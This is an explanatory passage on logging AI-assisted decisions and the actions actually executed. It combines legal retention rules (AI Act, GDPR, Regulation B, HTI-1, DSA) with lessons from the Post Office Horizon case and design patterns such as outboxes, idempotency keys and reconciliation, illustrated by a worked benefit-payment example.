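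Where the rules do apply, consumers can ask about the logic of the technology, how the business used its output, and what the outcome was for them. Answering them again requires records of both the recommendation and the decision. Businesses must keep consumers' requests and their own responses for at least 24 months. This rule doesn't cover the underlying log entries, so a business that waits for a request before collecting them may find that some no longer exist.

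### Two US rules on the "action taken"

Lenders in the United States have had to report the "action taken" on applications since long before machine learning was common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant whether it has approved the application, refused it or made a counteroffer. When the creditor takes adverse action, such as a refusal, its written notice must state the action taken and either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the regulator's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Federal mortgage reporting also uses the phrase "action taken".

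The "action taken" in Regulation B is usually a decision in the sense used here. If a model recommends declining an application and an underwriter offers a smaller loan instead, the notice would record a counteroffer, but not whether the applicant accepted it or whether the bank's transfer of the money succeeded. The executed action can itself serve as the notice, because the commentary lets a creditor notify an applicant of approval by implication, for instance by handing over the money. Closing an existing account can also be adverse action, and the notice then records an action that directly changes the customer's position.

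Regulation B has stronger retention requirements than the AI Act. For 25 months after notifying a consumer, a creditor must keep the application, the notice, the statement of reasons and any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application. For most business credit the period is 12 months, with shorter periods for larger businesses. A credit score that the lender used is covered, so the lender must keep both the recommendation and the decision. It does not have to keep a record of how a reviewer got from one to the other, beyond what appears in the statement of reasons.

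HTI-1, a rule that the US health department issued in 2024, uses "action taken" in a different sense. The rule sets conditions for certifying electronic health record software. It required the software to let clinicians give feedback on certain decision-support alerts and to let the hospital export that feedback in a computable format. Each entry had to include at least the alert, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. Here, the action most naturally means what the clinician did with the alert, such as accepting or dismissing it. If a doctor accepts advice to order an antibiotic, the feedback data may record the acceptance, but the nurse's entry in the patient's chart is what shows that the patient received the dose.

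The feedback condition also left out the rule's separate category for predictive models. It covered only "evidence-based" support, such as an alert that follows a clinical guideline. A hospital could therefore receive exportable feedback on a simple drug warning but none on a sepsis model trained on patient data. The rule placed the duty on software developers and did not require hospitals to keep the export for any set period. In December 2025 the department proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove or cut back many certification criteria, including parts of the one on decision support. Developers can check the current text of that criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), to see whether the feedback condition is binding.

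### How long to keep the records

The GDPR lets an organisation keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require. An auditor of the benefit case might want the logs for years, but the woman might reasonably object to the agency keeping her payslip that long. The AI Act does not resolve this conflict, because data protection law can override its six-month minimum, and the period "appropriate to the intended purpose" could be much longer than six months.

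Some laws set a definite, longer period. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulator has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The GDPR allows for such duties, because a person's right to have data erased does not apply where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception justifies keeping particular records for a stated reason, but not keeping everything indefinitely in case someone sues.

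Other rules require deletion. If a court or authority rejects a police request to use biometric identification on footage, the police must stop using it and delete the personal data linked to that use. The Digital Omnibus lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. By contrast, the EU's AI Office can order operators under its supervision to retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. With some exceptions, it supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms.

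An organisation can ease the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each item of data. In the benefit case, the agency could delete the image of the payslip once it had confirmed the woman's employment, and keep a short entry recording that she had sent one and a caseworker had accepted it. Related records also need compatible retention periods. If the agency deletes its recommendation log after six months but keeps the ledger for seven years, an auditor in the third year would see the withheld payment but no record of a model, and might wrongly conclude that the agency had not used one. The agency could prevent this mistake by keeping the recommendation's date, result and model version for as long as it keeps the payment entry. These details contain very little personal data.

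A written retention policy does not guarantee that the logs exist. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have such a policy but often cannot prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

| Rule | Recommendation | Human review | Decision or executed action | Who keeps what, and how long | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Automatic log of relevant events | Ability to override; names of verifiers for remote biometric identification | Not named in the general logging duty | Provider and deployer keep logs they control for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
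| AI Act, Article 86 | System's role, on request | Where needed to explain that role | Main elements of the decision, on request | Deployer explains; no retention period | Since 2 August 2026, but early reach uncertain |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No specific log | Evidence that it was meaningful | No specific log | Organisation keeps data no longer than necessary | In force; amendments proposed |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No specific log | Evidence that it was meaningful | Information for the person; guidance advises recording decisions and changes | Organisation; no fixed period | In force |
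| California privacy rules | Logic and use of the output, on request | Evidence for the three-part test | Outcome, on request | Business keeps requests and responses for 24 months | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |
| Regulation B | Information used in the evaluation | Not separately required | Notice of the action taken, usually a decision | Creditor keeps records for 25 months for consumers | In force |
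| HTI-1 feedback condition | The alert | Clinician's response and any comment | "Action taken" on the alert, not the treatment | Software allows export; no retention period | Check current text after the HTI-5 proposal |

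## Capturing the action where it is carried out

Since few laws require a record of the executed action, most organisations have to design one themselves. The work is easiest in this order:

1. Trace one case to the last system that can still change the outcome.
2. List everything after the model that can alter, delay or stop the action.
3. Have the system that acts write the entry, with an identifier that leads back to the recommendation.
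4. Keep the entry and the action together when software crashes, retries or gets no reply.
5. Record reversals as new entries.
6. Regularly compare the entries with a record from another system.

### Tracing a case to the end

A real case is a better guide than a diagram of the pipeline, which shows how its designers meant it to work. The case is easier to trace backwards from its effect. In the benefit case, the woman's bank statement shows no payment on 5 March. Suppose the agency's bank pays whoever is in the file the agency sends, and she was not in the file that day. The payment run creates that file from the status flags in the payment software, so the investigator checks her flag and finds that it is stale. An investigator who started from the model would reach the caseworker's override on 4 March and might well stop there, because the case looks settled.

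To check that a system is the last one, the investigator can ask whether anyone or anything after it can still stop the payment. If the run finishes at 14:00 but a finance officer can remove people from the file until it goes to the bank at 18:00, an entry logged at 14:00 is too early. The bank can also reject a payment, for instance because the account has closed. The agency can't log events inside the bank, but it can record that it sent the instruction and, separately, what the bank replied.

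One pipeline may have several end points. A monthly benefit goes out through the payment run, while a clerk might make an urgent payment through online banking. Tracing one ordinary case would miss the clerk's payment, so it is worth also tracing a case that a reviewer overrode and one the agency later reversed.

### What else can change the action

The list of things that can alter or stop an action should include the rules, reviewers, queues, time-outs and batch jobs described earlier. It should also include support engineers who can edit the database, the scripts they use to repair data, and old software that is still running. Support access is easy to miss because it is rarely part of the official process.

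For years, the UK Post Office left such access out of its public account of Horizon, the system it introduced in 2000 to keep its branches' accounts. Fujitsu ran the system. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to make good the shortfalls that Horizon showed, and the Post Office suspended or prosecuted some of them. A group of them sued, and the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times.

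The parties had long disagreed about whether anyone outside a branch could change its accounts. Computer Weekly reports that in 2015 the Post Office told a parliamentary committee that Horizon had no function to edit or remove transaction data once it was in a branch's accounts. In *Rider*, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office listed four ways that it, or Fujitsu on its instructions, could influence the accounts. One was to send a branch a correction, which the subpostmaster had to approve. This approval was a limited safeguard. A Post Office witness accepted in court that the branch had no choice for one common type of entry.

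Fraser found that Fujitsu's whole support team had for many years held a database role with much wider access, called APPSUP, although Fujitsu's own documents said they should not have it. Both sides' experts agreed that anyone with this role could do more or less whatever they wanted. The claimants' expert counted 2,175 uses between 2009 and 2019, but could not establish what most of them were for. Fujitsu had no logs of privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when such users logged on and off.

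Design documents are not a safe basis for the list either. According to the design document for Horizon's transaction correction tool, the tool would only insert new records. The Post Office's solicitors told the claimants that staff had used it 2,297 times, all but once to change an existing record. The solicitors said these changes mostly unlocked stuck accounts and did not affect balances, but someone who relied on the design document would not have known about them. A better method is to query the database for the accounts that have permission to change payment data, and then ask the people who hold those accounts what they do with them.

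### Letting the acting system write the entry

The system that carries out an action should write the log entry once the action has succeeded or failed, because an entry from the software that ordered the action is evidence only that the action was ordered.

A correlation identifier connects this entry to the earlier ones. When the model recommends a suspension, its software creates an identifier, such as R-48213. The caseworker's software stores the identifier with the decision. The instruction to the payment software includes it, and the payment software copies it into the ledger. Each handover needs a test to confirm that the identifier arrives.

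Batch jobs often lose the identifier. Tools such as OpenTelemetry pass identifiers along automatically when one program calls another, but the payment run of 5 March started on a schedule. No program called it on the woman's behalf, so none was passed to it. The run can write R-48213 in the ledger only if that identifier is stored next to her status flag in the data the run reads.

Machine-learning tools usually log the model's output, rule engines log which rules applied, and infrastructure tools log whether the software was working, with no shared reference to the decision. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem". It identifies more than 25 logging formats, finds that none covers all of this, and proposes a single record for each decision. The record's main groups of fields cover the decision's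 inputs, logic, connected systems, quality, human overrides and timing, but none is specifically for the executed action, so an agency that adopted the format would still need an entry from its payment software. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance for banks and other financial firms that use AI agents, is closer to what the agency needs because it recommends logging the actions taken and their downstream effects as well as the decision.

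Each action also needs its own identifier. One recommendation can lead to a suspension, a letter and a later reinstatement, all of which share R-48213. Some actions follow no recommendation, as when an official suspends a payment by hand after a telephone call. The payment software should accept and log these with the recommendation field empty. If it requires a correlation identifier for every entry, the suspensions that most need an explanation will be missing from the log.

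Horizon's records of National Lottery sales were poor partly because the system that made the sale did not write the entry. Branches sold tickets on terminals belonging to Camelot, the lottery operator, which sent no data to Horizon, so staff had to enter the sales separately. In 2012 the Post Office began to feed Camelot's data into Horizon automatically. The value of lottery-related accounting corrections fell from £22.8 million in 2007 to £4.5 million in 2011 and below £1 million in 2012, so the feed can explain at most part of the fall. The feed also introduced errors, in one case reducing a subpostmaster's recorded stock of scratch cards when it should have increased it. A Post Office witness first blamed a data entry error by staff, then accepted in court that nobody had entered the data manually.

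### Two writes and one crash

Suppose the payment software suspends a benefit in its ledger and then sends an entry to a separate log. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls this a dual write. If the software crashes between the two steps, the benefit stops but the log has no entry. If the software sends the log entry first, the log may record a suspension that never happened. arc42's *transactional outbox*, a guide for software architects, calls this a "ghost event". Ghost events can mislead auditors and also cause other programs to act on them. In AWS's example, an airline booking fails, but the notification still goes out and another program processes payment for the booking.

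A program that keeps retrying until the log responds can still lose the entry. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, explains that an entry held in memory is lost if the program crashes. Saving the entry to disk first adds another write, which can fail in the same way.

The transactional outbox solves the problem with a database transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. For a suspension it works as follows:

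1. The payment software starts a transaction and changes the claimant's status to "suspended".
2. In the same transaction, it adds a row to an "outbox" table in the same database, with the action, the time and the correlation identifier.
3. The database commits both changes. If either fails, it undoes both.
4. A separate program, the relay, reads the new row and sends it to the log.
5. When the log confirms receipt, the relay marks the row as sent or deletes it.

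If the relay crashes, the row is still there when it restarts. If it crashes after sending the row but before marking it as sent, it will send the row again, so the log has to recognise and discard duplicates. Order matters too, because if "resumed" reaches the log before "suspended", the log will show a claimant's benefit as suspended when she is receiving it.

The outbox requires an extra table and a relay that someone has to monitor. It also delays the log entry, so an official who checks the log a few seconds after a suspension may not see it yet. Developers have to add the outbox row in every part of the program that can change a claimant's status. An engineer who edits the status directly in the database, as Fujitsu's support team could, will leave no row unless they add one themselves.

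Change data capture would normally catch that edit. Databases commonly keep an internal list of every change they commit, and change data capture turns this list into log entries. It needs no outbox table and little change to the payment software. But the database has to support it, and a raw entry might show that a status went from "active" to "suspended" without showing why, unless the same row also contains the reason and the correlation identifier. Databases also delete old changes after a time, so if the software that reads them is down for too long, it may miss some permanently. The two methods can be combined by having a relay use change data capture to read the outbox.

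A small organisation may not need either if its ledger and log are tables in one database, because a single transaction can write to both. However, anyone who can alter the ledger may then also be able to alter the log.

None of these methods can include another organisation's action in the transaction. The agency's database can undo its own changes, but not a transfer that the bank has already made. When an action involves several services with their own databases, AWS recommends a saga, in which a coordinating program runs the steps one by one and, if one fails, runs further steps to compensate for those already completed. The log should include the compensating steps too, since a claimant may have noticed the original ones.

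### Retries and missing replies

The agency tells its bank to pay 640 euros and gets no reply. Either the instruction never arrived, or the bank paid and the reply got lost. If the agency sends the instruction again, the bank may pay the woman twice, but if it doesn't, she may receive nothing.

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to an instruction and repeats on every retry, which makes it safe to try again. The bank keeps a list of the keys it has processed, and when it receives one again, it returns the original result without paying again. The key has to identify the payment and not the attempt, because the bank would treat a retry with a new key as a new payment. The correlation identifier R-48213 would be too broad, since the bank might then discard a later payment in the same case as a repeat. "R-48213, March payment" would work, as long as any additional payment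 for March gets a different key.

Horizon had a similar safeguard, which failed in March 2010. Each entry was supposed to have a unique journal number, so the system would recognise a second message with the same number as a repeat. A subpostmaster was moving £4,000 from one part of the branch's stock to another when the system crashed. According to Fujitsu's notes, a request and its retry both timed out, and both later succeeded. Horizon recorded £4,000 going out and £8,000 coming in, so the branch appeared to be £4,000 short.

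Fujitsu's engineers corrected the balance but could not fully explain the error. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office, told the court that the database should never have accepted the same number twice. Someone at Fujitsu nevertheless changed the recorded cause to "General - User". Fraser found nothing to suggest that the subpostmaster was at fault and concluded that Horizon had a bug. Logging every attempt with its key would not prevent such a failure, but it would help an investigator distinguish one payment recorded twice from two real payments.

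Time-outs also caused trouble with MoneyGram, a money transfer service that branches offered. For most of 2016, when a transfer timed out at the counter, Horizon showed an error message, cancelled the transaction and kept no record of it there. An internal document that Fraser quotes says the funds "may or may not have been committed" on MoneyGram's side, so Horizon could cancel a transaction that MoneyGram had completed.

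In a better design, the software writes an entry before it contacts the other system and never changes that entry. If no reply comes, it adds a second entry that records the result as unknown. It then queries the other system for the outcome, using the same idempotency key, and records the answer in a third entry. Someone should be responsible for cases that remain unknown after a set time. Reports should count unknown cases separately, because an official who sees a payment listed as failed may send the money again by another route.

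### Partial execution and work done by hand

In November 2007, Horizon recorded that a branch had sold 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, but recorded no payment for them. Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite entry in the branch's records to cancel the sale, and made another correction in the Post Office's central accounts. The branch then showed a loss of $1,000. A Fujitsu engineer described this as a genuine loss at the branch, but Fraser concluded that the corrections had caused it, because their amounts should have matched and did not. In its notes on the original error, Fujitsu wrote that "it's best that the branch is not advised".

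Partly completed actions are hard to describe with a single status. Suspending a benefit, for example, may mean stopping the main payment, stopping a housing supplement and sending a letter. If the letter doesn't go out, someone who reads "completed" in the log won't realize that the claimant hasn't been told why her money stopped, and someone who reads "failed" may think the payments continued. Logging each step separately avoids this. For payments, the entry should give both the amount ordered and the amount paid.

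Some actions take place outside any software, as when an official hands over an emergency payment in cash or a nurse gives a patient a tablet. The person who acted should make the entry and record both the time of the action and the time of writing. Otherwise, a payment made on Friday but entered on Monday may appear in the log as Monday's. A barcode on the form or medicine packet can supply the correlation identifier without typing. If the forms are numbered consecutively, an auditor can tell from a gap in the numbers that a form is missing.

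Such entries depend on people's memory and honesty, so it helps if someone else confirms them, such as the person who received the cash. Fujitsu had forms for changes that its engineers made to branch data. But Fraser found that staff had issued a considerable share of them after the change, and that in many cases the person who raised the form was also meant to monitor the work.

### A reversal under the wrong name

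When the agency paid the 640 euros on 12 March, its software rightly added a new ledger entry and kept the one from 5 March. If the software had instead changed "withheld" to "paid", nobody could have seen the seven-day delay. The entry for a reversal should also refer to the entry it reverses, which the agency's did not, and should name the person or system that made the reversal.

At the Post Office's Lepton branch, Horizon got the last of these wrong. On 4 October 2012, a customer paid a telephone bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80 and taking £3.91 in change. The system failed, and as it recovered it automatically reversed the bill payment. The Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the £76.09. He denied having reversed anything, and hired a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation.

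*Horizon data Lepton SPSO 191320* (Rose, 2013), written by a fraud analyst at the Post Office, examines a transaction reversal. Credence, the reporting system that the Post Office used in investigations, showed the reversal under the subpostmaster's user ID, with a code for a type of reversal that normally requires someone to type in the original transaction number. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, examined more detailed logs and found that the recovery process had made the reversal. An internal email later published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry acknowledged that both Credence and the Horizon logs made it look as if a person had entered the reversal by hand.

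Rose worried because the Post Office used the standard logs as evidence in court. She wrote that if staff did not know which extra reports to request, "we would not be giving a true picture". She suggested a separate code, SR, for "system reversed", and Jenkins replied that an extra column would be relatively simple to add. A senior Post Office witness told the court in 2019 that she did not believe anyone had acted on the suggestion. Rose still thought Horizon had worked as it should. Fraser disagreed because the recovery could cost a customer or subpostmaster money.

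Entries that Fujitsu's staff inserted could also appear under a subpostmaster's name. In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, the software labelled an entry inserted at a counter with the ID of whoever was logged on there. An engineer could also choose a counter number that the branch used. Godeseth had first stated in writing that such entries would have a counter number above 32, which would have made them easy to recognise. He learned only weeks before the trial that this was wrong. Some engineers added a comment with the support ticket number, but subpostmasters couldn't see these comments.

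In both situations, Horizon used the ID of the person logged on as the ID of whoever had acted. Who was logged on and who acted are separate facts and need separate fields. Other organisations can easily make the same mistake, for example when an overnight script runs under the login of the employee who wrote it. The log would then attribute thousands of the script's suspensions to that employee.

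More detailed data existed throughout. In *Third Witness Statement*, Patterson told the inquiry on Fujitsu's behalf that the company's contract had required an audit trail of "all Transactions and Events" from the outset. Unlike Credence, the audit store included the keys that staff pressed in the branch. But the Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which charged for requests above a yearly allowance, and usually relied on Credence instead. Fraser thought that Credence was adequate for many routine corrections, but that the Post Office should consult the audit data whenever it disputed a subpostmaster's account of events, and certainly before a prosecution. The audit store had some gaps and duplicates, but it was still far better evidence than Credence. An organisation that wants its investigators to use its best record should make that record cheap and quick to obtain.

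### Reconciling the decisions with the ledger

Reconciliation compares two separately written records in both directions to find entries that appear in only one or that conflict. It has to be done case by case, as a hypothetical month at the benefits agency shows. A model recommended 1,000 suspensions, of which reviewers accepted 900 and overrode 100, but the payment ledger shows 930 suspensions.

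Someone who compares only the totals for accepted and executed suspensions will find a difference of 30. Matching each case by its correlation identifier gives a different picture:

| Recommendation and review | Suspended in the ledger | Not suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended and accepted | 890 | **10** |
| Recommended but overridden | **25** | 75 |
| No recommendation | **15** | Not applicable |

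The figures in bold are the mismatches, and they add up to 50. The totals differ by only 30 because the errors partly cancel out. If *u* is the number of suspensions in the ledger that no reviewer accepted (here 40) and *m* is the number of accepted suspensions missing from it (here 10), the totals differ by *u* − *m*, while the number of mismatches is *u* + *m*. If 40 accepted suspensions had been missing from the ledger instead of 10, both totals would have been 900 despite 80 mismatches.

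The 25 suspensions that went ahead despite an override are the most urgent, because these people lost money that a reviewer had decided they should keep. At 640 euros each, they are short a total of 16,000 euros for the month. The likely causes are an override that never reached the payment software, one that arrived after the payment run had started, or a stale flag like the woman's. Some of the 25 may be legitimate, for example because another department ordered the suspension. A quarter of all overrides were not carried out, compared with only about 1% of acceptances, which suggests a fault in how the agency transmits overrides rather than a general problem with its payment software. Anyone who looked only at the decision log would think reviewers had protected 100 people instead of 75.

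The ten accepted suspensions that never happened suggest that instructions were lost, timed out or are still in a queue. The payment software may also have rightly refused them, for instance because the claim had already ended. These claimants kept their money, so they are unlikely to complain, and without complaints the agency may not discover the fault. It may later demand the money back from people who didn't know anything was wrong.

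The 15 suspensions without a recommendation point to another route into the payment software, such as manual action by officials, an old rule that is still running, or a second model whose output nobody logs. A check that only looked up each recommendation in the ledger would miss these suspensions, so the comparison has to run in both directions.

Before investigating, the agency should check for failed matches. If a suspension loses its identifier on the way to the ledger, it is counted twice, once among the ten that seem not to have happened and once among the 15 without a recommendation. If the agency compares names and dates and finds four such pairs, the mismatches fall from 50 to 42, leaving four lost identifiers to investigate. The 890 matched cases also need checking, because the ledger may show the wrong amount or the wrong month.

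Differences between clocks can also produce false mismatches. The timestamps in Credence and in Fujitsu's data differed by an hour. At the Lepton branch, Rose's summary puts the reversal of a bill payment at 10:37 and the payment itself at 10:42. An agency should use one time standard throughout, and wait until a payment run has finished before it counts a suspension as missing.

Comparing the log with the ledger reveals little unless the two records are independent. If an outbox copies entries from the ledger to the log, the comparison tests only whether the copying works. A payment marked "paid" in the ledger when no money moved will also be marked "paid" in the log. To find that error, the agency needs its bank statement, which the bank produces separately.

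A mismatch does not show which record is wrong. The Post Office compared branch data from Horizon with data from its clients, such as banks and energy companies, and a central team sent corrections to branches when the two disagreed. The Post Office has issued more than 100,000 corrections each year since 2006. But the experts in the case agreed that errors in clients' data had also caused discrepancies in branch accounts, and subpostmasters could not record a dispute in Horizon. The benefits agency should look at the evidence in each case before it changes either record, and let the claimant contest the result.

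An agency can also reconcile its records before the money is due. If the agency had compared the draft payment file with the decision log on the morning of 5 March, it would have seen that the woman's benefit was to continue but that she was missing from the file. A clerk could then have corrected the flag before the file went to the bank.

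## What the record of one case should contain

Reconciliation can show that a payment is missing, but an investigator also needs to know what the model proposed, what the caseworker decided and what the payment software did. The case record holds this information in linked entries, each from the system or person closest to the event.

| Entry | Field | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | Its own identifier and the correlation identifier | Other entries can refer to it, and staff can join entries from different systems |
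| | Time of the event and time of writing | A reader can spot an entry that someone wrote after a complaint |
| | Who or what wrote it | Two entries from one source do not confirm each other |
| | Links to other entries, with the type of link | Two events in one case may have nothing to do with each other |
| Recommendation | Model version, rule version and threshold | If a version turns out to be faulty, the agency can find everyone it affected |
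| | Inputs as they stood at the time | The source data may change the next day |
| | Score, category and proposed action | Nobody can evaluate the model without them |
| Decision | The choice, and the person or rule with authority to make it | The choice may differ from the recommendation, and may be invalid without authority |
| | Grounds, conditions and end date | The person affected can challenge the decision, and staff can tell when it lapses |
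| Executed action | The action and its parameters, as ordered and as carried out | "Paid" does not show how much, when or to which account |
| | Who or what carried it out, separately from who was logged on | Otherwise an automatic action can appear under an employee's name |
| | Result (done, partly done, not done, failed or unknown) and immediate trigger | The trigger may be something other than the decision |
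| Effect | Confirmation and its source | The bank knows whether the money arrived |
| | Known effect, and what remains unknown | A blank could mean "no harm" or "nobody asked" |
| Reversal | The entry it reverses, who reversed it and why | The original action stays visible |

The type of link matters because a correlation identifier shows only that entries belong to the same case. The recommendation to suspend the woman's benefit and the missed payment two days later would share an identifier, and a reader might well assume that the first caused the second. Links such as "carries out", "overrides" and "triggered by" prevent this mistake, provided the software writes "carries out" only when it acted on that instruction.

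Inputs need a date because databases change. If the claimant's employer's late payroll report arrives on 6 March, someone who looks up the data on 10 March will see a steady job that the model apparently didn't take into account. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a design for supervising AI agents that coordinate hospital care, takes a dated snapshot of the patient's data before the agent proposes anything. It also stores the snapshot's hash, a short string computed from the data, which changes if the data change.

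### One row or several entries

Many systems keep one row per case with a status column. In the benefit case, that column might have contained "suspend" on 3 March, "continue" on 4 March, "withheld" on 5 March and "paid" from 12 March. Each value would have overwritten the one before it, leaving only "paid". The column would also have mixed different kinds of information, since "suspend" was a proposal, "continue" was a choice, and "withheld" and "paid" were results. Any system that can update the row can also erase what another system wrote. If each system adds separate entries instead, none of them needs permission to change another's.

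Separate entries also make a missing action easier to find. The agency can search for decisions more than two days old with no executed action linked to them. In a single row, "continue" looks the same whether or not the payment went out.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a record structure for AI agents that label data from heating and cooling equipment. When a reviewer rejects an agent's argument for a label, the argument stays in the record but no longer counts towards the result. The record also keeps the original text of any argument that is edited. The documents share an identifier, so one query can return the whole history.

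Officials who answer the telephone still need a current status. Software can compute it from the entries and display it with the time of the latest entry. The main disadvantage of separate entries is that an entry can lose its identifier and become detached from the case, which can't happen to a column in a row.

### The benefit case written out

The agency could have recorded the benefit case as follows, with details invented where needed. Every entry has the correlation identifier R-48213 and the time it was written, which in this example is within a minute of the event.

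| No. | Event time | Source | Content | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:12 | Model software | **Recommendation:** suspend. Score 81, threshold 75, model version 4.2, rule set 17. Inputs as of 2 March: claim details, no payroll report for January | None |
| 2 | 4 March, 11:40 | Caseworker 117 | **Decision:** continue the benefit and request a payslip by 18 March. Grounds: this employer has reported late before. Authority: rule 12, which lets caseworkers ask for evidence before suspending | Overrides 1 |
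| 3 | 4 March, 11:42 | Case software | **Executed action:** payslip request to her online account, done | Carries out 2 |
| 4 | 5 March, 18:00 | Payment software | **Executed action:** payment not done. Due 640 euros, paid 0 euros. Reason: flag "bank details under check", dated 9 February | Triggered by flag B-2207 |
| 5 | 12 March, 09:30 | Payments officer 42 | **Finding:** the check behind B-2207 ended on 20 February, but the payment software kept the flag | Explains 4 |
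| 6 | 12 March, 09:45 | Payments officer 42 | **Decision:** remove the flag and pay 640 euros today. Grounds: the decision to continue the benefit still stands | Based on 2 and 5 |
| 7 | 12 March, 09:50 | Payment software | **Executed action:** removal of flag B-2207, done | Carries out 6 |
| 8 | 12 March, 10:05 | Payment software | **Executed action:** instruction to the bank to pay 640 euros to the account ending 381, sent. Payment key: "R-48213, March payment" | Carries out 6, reverses 4 |
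| 9 | 12 March, 15:10 | Bank | **Confirmation:** 640 euros credited | Confirms 8 |
| 10 | 12 March, 15:30 | Payments officer 42 | **Effect:** money seven days late. Consequences for her unknown, not yet asked | Follows from 4 and 9 |
| 11 | 16 March, 10:20 | Caseworker 117 | **Decision:** accept the payslip, no further check | Completes 2 |

An official who opened this record on 6 March would see the missed payment next to the decision to continue the benefit, and would not tell the woman that her money was on its way. An auditor would see that the missed payment is linked to the flag but not to the model's recommendation.

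Entry 5 is labelled as a finding because a person inferred it. If the officer was wrong about the flag, a later entry can correct the explanation without changing what the payment software logged in entry 4. Entry 8 reverses the missed payment, but the seven days without money remain in the record as an effect.

### How published designs treat execution

FHIR, HL7's widely used standard for exchanging health data, already separates these steps. It distinguishes requests from events. A request can be a proposal, a plan or an order, and an event can point back to the request it is based on. According to HL7's draft guide *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, decision-support software typically produces a request marked as a proposal. A doctor's order for an antibiotic would then be a second request, and the dose the nurse gives would be an event.

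HL7's FHIR standard lets an event have the status "not-done" with a reason, which is what entry 4 needs. Requests have separate statuses for an order that someone revoked and for an entry made in error, and a new request can link to any earlier request it replaces.

ClinGuard's record goes from the agent's proposal to the action, its execution status and any rollback. In Wu and colleagues' example, an agent proposes sending a nursing facility a referral without a required screening form. The software's verdict is "revise", the action is a draft task to obtain the form, and the execution status is "pending". The record includes its own hash, so changing "pending" to "done" later would cause a mismatch. The result therefore needs a new entry, and ClinGuard collects delivery confirmations in a separate stream for each episode of care.

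Wu and colleagues tested their software on synthetic and past patient data, not in live care. In the synthetic cases, it caught at least 99% of the records they had altered to report a partly executed action as complete. But no transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the tests don't show how well the design records an approved action that was carried out.

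Each record in the Decision Event Schema, which Solozobov proposed in April 2026, covers one decision and has no field for the executed action. For 4 March, the record would hold the original output ("suspend"), the overridden output ("continue"), the caseworker's pseudonym and reason, and the time of the override. The main output field must match the caseworker's choice, so it would contain "continue". The schema can also specify which systems should receive the decision and how they should behave if something fails.

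Execution could fit into the schema in two ways. First, the payment software could add its result in a linked record that cites the decision's identifier. The schema already requires later information to be added this way, because it seals each event with a hash, but the agency would have to design the fields. Second, the payment run could log its own decision event, since it applies a rule that withholds the money if the flag is set. That event would list its inputs, including the flag, and the decisions it drew on. The caseworker's decision would be missing from the list, so an investigator could see the fault immediately. The event would record the decision to withhold the money, but to show that a payment had gone out, the agency would still need the bank's confirmation.

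### A legally prescribed record of an action

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a record that begins with the action. Under Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, a hosting service must give a user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes their content, restricts their payments or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Online platforms must also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

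In the DSA Transparency Database's *API and Schema*, one statement of reasons can cover several restrictions. The sample record lists four: disabling access to a video, ending the user's payments, suspending the service and suspending the account. Other fields record the facts, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under it, whether software detected the content, whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, and the start and end dates. The DSA Transparency Database's *Research API* defines the start date as the date of application of the decision, which is close to the date the action was executed.

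With this starting point, the platform has a reason to write to the author even if a moderator decided to leave the post up and an older filter removed it anyway. A log of moderators' decisions would not give it one. However, the public format has no field for what a model proposed, so it is of little use for evaluating models. The platform also writes the statement itself, so the start date is the platform's own claim that the restriction took effect.

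### Ten questions about the decision

How much such statements must contain depends on what a reader needs to do with them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists four uses: to explain why something has a certain status, to know what the status can be relied on for, to work out the decision again (or see why that is impossible), and to challenge it. A decision record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader who has only the record and the items it cites do all four.

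Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, arguing for each that if a record leaves it unanswered, at least one of the uses fails. The table applies the questions to the caseworker's decision of 4 March. It also gives Brandes's results for the DSA database, which cover what the database's 35 fields can hold and how many of 25 real statements, each from a different platform, answered each question in full.

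| Question | The caseworker's decision | Room in the DSA format | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The model proposed suspension | Partial | 7 |
| Why was this not already settled? | A payroll report was missing, but the employer often reports late | None | 0 |
| On what material was it decided? | Claim details and payroll data as of 2 March | Full | 7 |
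| Who or what decided? | Caseworker 117 | Full | 25 |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Rule 12: ask for evidence first | Full | 7 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | The benefit continues, pending a payslip by 18 March | Full | 25 |
| What does the status not establish? | That she still has the job | Partial | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | She sends the payslip in time | None | 1 |
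| Can the decision be re-derived? | Not fully, since it involved judgement | None | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can it be challenged? | The agency's appeals office, if the facts or the rule are wrong | None | 0 |

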